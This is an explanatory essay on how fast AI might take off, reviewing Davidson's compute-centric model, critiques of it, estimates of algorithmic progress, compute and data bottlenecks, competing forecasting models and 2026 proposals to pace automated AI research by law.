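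Kannegieter also worried about the supply of good training data, which the model leaves out. Davidson replied that the review made "a lot of good points" but disagreed with parts of it. Kannegieter accepted that breakthroughs in AI-generated data would help, but said each example would have to be accurate and the data as a whole would have to match how often different situations occur in the real world.

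Davidson has also called the model's treatment of investment "a significant weakness of the report", because he assumed how fast spending would rise instead of working out what companies would gain from it. He concedes that takeoff would be slower if displaced workers took time to find new tasks, but he expects this to matter less in AI research, where AI is unlikely to take over a whole job at once.

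A reviewer of the draft questioned Davidson's estimate of the gap. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* argues that comparisons within a single skill, such as the compute needed to go from amateur to champion at Go, are weak evidence of the difference between the easiest and hardest jobs in the economy. Evidence from brains sets only a minimum for the gap. When several pieces of evidence each set a minimum, the highest one should count, but Davidson had roughly averaged them with the rest. The reviewer therefore suspected that Davidson's gap was too small and his model's takeoff too fast.

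Yet the same reviewer thought takeoff could easily be faster and sooner than the model predicts. New techniques might give AI new abilities, which a measure of efficiency wouldn't capture. The reviewer's example was chain of thought, in which a model works through a problem in writing before answering. Algorithmic gains can also grow with scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older language model design, increased with the amount of compute. If that pattern continued from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP, treating the advantage as a fixed multiplier would understate it about 150-fold.

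The reviewer also noted that progress can accelerate without limit only if the delay between inventing an improvement and using it keeps shrinking. If each new system needed at least a month of testing, for instance, there could be no more than twelve generations a year, however quickly AI researchers worked. The reviewer recommended testing the model by starting it in 2012 and checking how well it predicted the following decade. Without such a test, the model's output is only as reliable as the guesses used as inputs.

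### The inputs in late 2026

Davidson's estimate of algorithmic progress now looks much too low. His model assumes that human effort alone would make algorithms about 36% more efficient each year once investors had recognized AI's potential. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated a sixfold gain per year. At that rate, better algorithms would cross a 10,000-fold gap in 5.1 years even if nobody trained on more chips.

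Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, later described the same trend in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), writing that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train.

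It would be wrong to set that figure directly against Davidson's 10^36, which assumes 2020's algorithms. The conversion depends on how much algorithms improved in the six years to 2026:

| Rate of algorithmic progress | 10^26 FLOP in 2026, in 2020 terms | Davidson's 10^36 FLOP, with 2026 algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2.5 years (Davidson's cautious figure for past progress) | 5 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^35 |
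| Doubling every year | 6 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^34 |
| Sixfold every year (Ho and colleagues) | 5 × 10^30 | 2.1 × 10^31 |

On the slowest conversion, AGI would require about two billion times as much effective compute as these models. That gap is hard to believe when AI researchers already give the models so much of their daily work, so either Davidson's requirement is too high or algorithms have improved faster than he assumed. At the sixfold rate, AGI would require about 200,000 times as much effective compute, and the models are within a factor of about 20 of the 10^32 FLOP at which he expected 20%-AI. Kaplan's figure is therefore compatible with a requirement of 10^36 FLOP only if algorithms have improved very quickly. The sixfold rate may not have held for all six years, and gains on benchmarks may not carry over fully to AGI.

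Either explanation makes takeoff faster in the model. AI crosses the gap faster if algorithmic progress is quicker, and a lower requirement leaves less room for a wide gap. With a lower requirement, labs also reach 20%-AI while their largest training runs still use a small share of the world's chips, so they can scale up faster from there. When Davidson reran the simulations with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP, the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033.

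A lower compute requirement helps the post's argument only up to a point, because a lab that trains AGI on fewer chips has fewer chips to run its AI workforce on. Davidson's figure of 100 million AI researchers assumed a training run of 10^32 FLOP. On the same assumptions, a lab that needed only 10^28 FLOP could run about 10,000. Davidson warned that below this level there might be too few to speed up research much.

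## What could slow progress down: compute, data and deliberate restraint

A lab could gain 100,000 times as many researchers without gaining any more chips. Researchers find better algorithms largely by experiment. They train a model with some change, compare it with one that lacks the change, and keep what works. Each test occupies chips, sometimes for weeks. The last step of Davidson's argument, that a vast workforce would lead to much faster progress, could therefore fail for lack of chips. It could also fail for lack of training data, or because people decide to go slower.

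### More minds, same chips

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine their employer fully automated. Thirty AI copies would replace each employee, and each copy would think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold rise in cognitive labour. The supply of chips for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports that most of the five saw the time experiments take to run as the main limit. One said tasks were already queuing for chips. The researchers' guesses for the overall pace of AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times the normal rate.

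They also disagreed about whether the speed-up would last. One expected it to fade, so that three years' worth of progress would take under four months but ten years' worth would take three or four years. Another expected it to increase, so that three years' worth would take a year and ten years' worth would take only one or two years.

These guesses come from only five people, whom the interviewers found through their own professional networks, so they can't settle the matter. But they are lower than Davidson's 2023 model implies. A speed-up of 2 to 20 times from 900 times the labour corresponds to raising the size of the workforce to a power of 0.1 to 0.44, and the model's default was 0.7.

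Epoch AI had put the objection in economists' terms, and Davidson answered that version in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It uses a standard formula for combining two inputs:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute for experiments and L is cognitive labour, each set to 1 today. The parameter ρ measures how well one input can substitute for the other. If ρ is negative, the scarcer input limits the pace. With K fixed, Y stays below 2^(−1/ρ) however many researchers a lab adds.

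| ρ | Pace with 900 times the labour | Pace with 100,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 17 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 30 | 316 | none |

Epoch AI used −0.4, a value taken from a study of US manufacturing. At that value, Davidson's enormous workforce would make progress only 5.5 times as fast, so a decade of progress would take almost two years.

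Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide to AI research. The economic studies cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, not by factors of thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. He finds a ceiling on the speed-up below tenfold implausible and thinks ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0.

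His most important reply is that researchers need experiments, and chips matter only because experiments run on them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Research labor and the number of experiments then both grow during a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI algorithms faster and faster without more hardware.

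A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that the number of these doesn't increase. Davidson points out that training runs had grown much faster than the world's stock of chips over the previous decade, so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible, yet algorithms had kept improving. This reply is good but not decisive, because the number of AI researchers was also growing and could have made up for the loss. Some techniques also work only at scale. One of Forethought's interviewees cited training on human feedback, which may do nothing for GPT-2 but works on GPT-3.

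In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour can replace compute. In their baseline model, the two were strong substitutes. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour could hardly replace compute at all, which would keep the maximum speed of progress close to today's pace. The compute objection therefore depends mainly on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones.

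Davidson concluded that compute limits would probably matter little at first but could stop an explosion later. He gave a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

### When software progress can accelerate

A large one-off speed-up leads to an explosion only if progress then keeps accelerating. As in Davidson's 2023 model, that happens on a fixed stock of chips only if r, the returns to research, is above 1, meaning that each doubling of total research effort more than doubles software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% less time than the one before if r is 1.2, and 28% less if r is 1.9.

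In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill gave central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Davidson, Chan, Winter and colleagues used this range in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They calculated that after full automation, AI progress would reach ten times its current pace within about a year and a half if r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way. This supports Davidson's view that progress would accelerate, but just reaching the tenfold pace could take longer than the "under a year" of the 2023 post.

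Those values of r also do not allow for a shortage of compute. Ho and Whitfill estimated that compute accounts for about two-thirds of the research input. If experiments stayed fixed while AI labour grew, r would fall to a third of its value, or roughly 0.4 to 0.6. If more efficient algorithms reduced the compute needed for each experiment at the same rate, as Davidson expects, this correction would be unnecessary.

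Davidson worries more about a related problem, which is that some better algorithms help only when developers also train larger models. If software progress would have been half as fast without growing training compute, r would be half as large, between 0.6 and 0.95. In a piece Forethought published in September 2026, Davidson conceded that this "could very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion.

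Parts of the research process could also be hard to automate. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computation to zero, training would still need half as much computation as before. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a growth spurt, a temporary acceleration that stalls when the unimproved part accounts for most of the computation.

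They also calculated that, for the feedback to sustain itself, each one-point gain on an index combining many AI benchmarks must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual increase since coding agents appeared is 9% per point, though it has been rising. On these figures, AI is already speeding up its own development, but not by enough to keep progress accelerating without more chips or people.

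Even an accelerating process could end quickly if software were already close to its limits. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) therefore estimated the size of the explosion as well as its speed. They gave about a 60% chance that, once AI fully automated AI research, software improvements would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that they would fit in more than ten years of progress.

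These are years of total progress, from chips and software combined. If software has supplied about half of that progress, a year at the tenfold software pace Davidson discussed in 2023 would equal about five years of total progress. That is between the two thresholds, so under the 2025 estimates it is a serious possibility but not the expected outcome. The estimates also imply about a 40% chance of three years' progress or less, which might not be enough to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. In 2023, by contrast, Davidson thought superintelligence would probably follow AGI within a year.

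The new estimates could be too high or too low. In the comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, its author called the assumed limits of software especially speculative. He agreed that a much wider range for those limits would be fair, which would make a very large explosion more likely.

### Practice on real problems

Data could be in short supply even if chips are not. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, argues that nobody becomes good at most things without practice. He doesn't expect automated AI research to lead quickly to superintelligence in every field, because the AI would lack real problems to practise on.

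The internet is full of code, and writing code is what programmers do. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of people doing the work. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Even an AI that learned more from each example would learn nothing about a task it had no examples of.

Reed doesn't think simulations can fill the gap, because an AI in a data centre can't tell whether it is improving at a job it doesn't understand. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In business and politics, some of the necessary information doesn't exist until customers or voters make their choices. Reed concludes that AI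 will have to learn these skills by being used in the economy, which is slow and expensive.

Davidson replied in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He accepts that a shortage of data on how to judge which research is worth doing could delay the automation of AI research. He also expects two slowdowns after that, one because AI will invent techniques that no human textbook or blog post explains, and another because it will have to create training data better than anything people can produce.

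Davidson thinks data problems would make every step harder by about the same proportion. In his example, without these problems, AI would take four months to become somewhat superhuman and one more month to reach superintelligence. With them, the two stages take six months and one and a half months, so progress is slower but still accelerates. He would be surprised if data limits more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion.

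For work outside the data centre, Davidson distinguishes a trained model from the method used to train it. A program trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method worked for both games. AI researchers could develop a learning method on mathematics and code, then check that it also works on accounting software and video games. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience per job to learn from.

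This answers Reed's point about missing records better than the point about markets, because recordings show how people do existing jobs but not how customers will react to something new. A reader of Davidson's essay also suggested that if good judgement in research depends on learning quickly from few examples, AI may not be able to keep accelerating its own progress until it learns as efficiently as people do.

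Even Davidson's own allowance for delay would double an eight-month takeoff to 16 months. He also guesses that AI would need up to another year after the explosion to automate most work in competitive industries. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed predicts a longer delay, with small frictions adding several years to takeoff.

### Forecasts built on thin data

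The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built another detailed model of takeoff after publishing *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly automates its own development. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before full automation.

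Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) brought their dates forward again. Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their reasons included faster progress on long coding tasks and the quality of a new Claude model.

*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the AI testing group METR, criticises the AI Futures Model for depending too much on one of its 33 parameters. That parameter determines whether the length of tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially, and changing it alone could move the predicted automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model has only eight parameters.

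More elaborate models can't make up for poor measurements. Ho and Whitfill regard their own estimates of r as weak. They measured research effort by counting published papers, which misses ideas from other fields. Language models, for example, use a design feature inspired by computer vision research. They had only an average rate of software progress to measure the results of that effort. Economists also developed the underlying equation for economies that grow by a few per cent a year. It sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that a large enough staff could make unlimited progress in five minutes.

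Ho and Whitfill therefore call for experiments. Researchers could vary algorithms and training data separately to find out how much of the progress credited to software comes from better data. They could give randomly chosen researchers larger or smaller compute budgets and compare what each group discovers. They could also test whether the algorithms that perform best in small training runs also do so in large ones. That last test would bear directly on the dispute over compute, but few organisations have enough chips to run it at the largest scale.

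AI companies could help by publishing figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how research spending is divided among people, experiments and running AI.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study of ordinary software development by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. The study found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. AI labs want more efficient algorithms rather than more releases, so the ratio may not carry over to AI research. But the study is a reason not to treat the amount of code AI writes as a measure of how much faster AI improves.

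Informed people still disagree widely about how fast AI will progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

### Choosing to go slower

Developers could limit how much AI speeds up AI research by keeping a new model away from their own research teams for a while, or by directing more of its labour to safety work. They might want to do this because, as Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, AI abilities could otherwise advance faster than safety research, decision-making inside companies and society's capacity to respond.

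Continuous progress makes restraint easier in some ways. It provides the early warning that *Continuity Assumptions* described. Each model also resembles the last, so existing tests and safeguards are more likely to work on it.

But continuous progress doesn't ensure that overseers see the measurements. Companies use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules don't cover this use adequately. Small steps also provide no obvious place to stop, because a company can always argue for one more model if it is only slightly more dangerous than the one already in use.

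On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation for the leading labs. It would let governments block risky training and make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

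A wait of this length would allow only four to six such handovers a year. It would barely affect a lab that needs a year to develop each model, but it would greatly slow one that could otherwise produce a successor every month. The previous model could continue its research during the wait. If software efficiency were already doubling every five weeks, it would still grow three- to sixfold in 60 to 90 days. The wait would mainly prevent each improvement from immediately speeding up the next.

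Continuous progress makes such a rule harder to write. A lab could release a series of models, none of them "much stronger" than the one before, and never have to wait. To prevent this, lawmakers would need to measure the total gain since the last review. Chan and colleagues suggest a related limit on how much capabilities may increase within a given period.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). On this view, established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The charge has some merit, because a large lab can afford mandatory assessments more easily than a new competitor can. Chan and colleagues, who favour preparing such controls, also warn that a government could misuse them to slow every company except a favoured one. But the objection is about who would benefit from the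 rules, not whether a wait would slow takeoff.

Competition between countries poses a different problem. If one lab stopped for 90 days while a rival advanced at ten times the old pace, the rival would gain about two and a half years of progress at the old pace. A lab that kept working with its previous model would lose less, but would still have a strong reason to cheat if it suspected others were cheating. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to develop ways to verify compliance before they need them.
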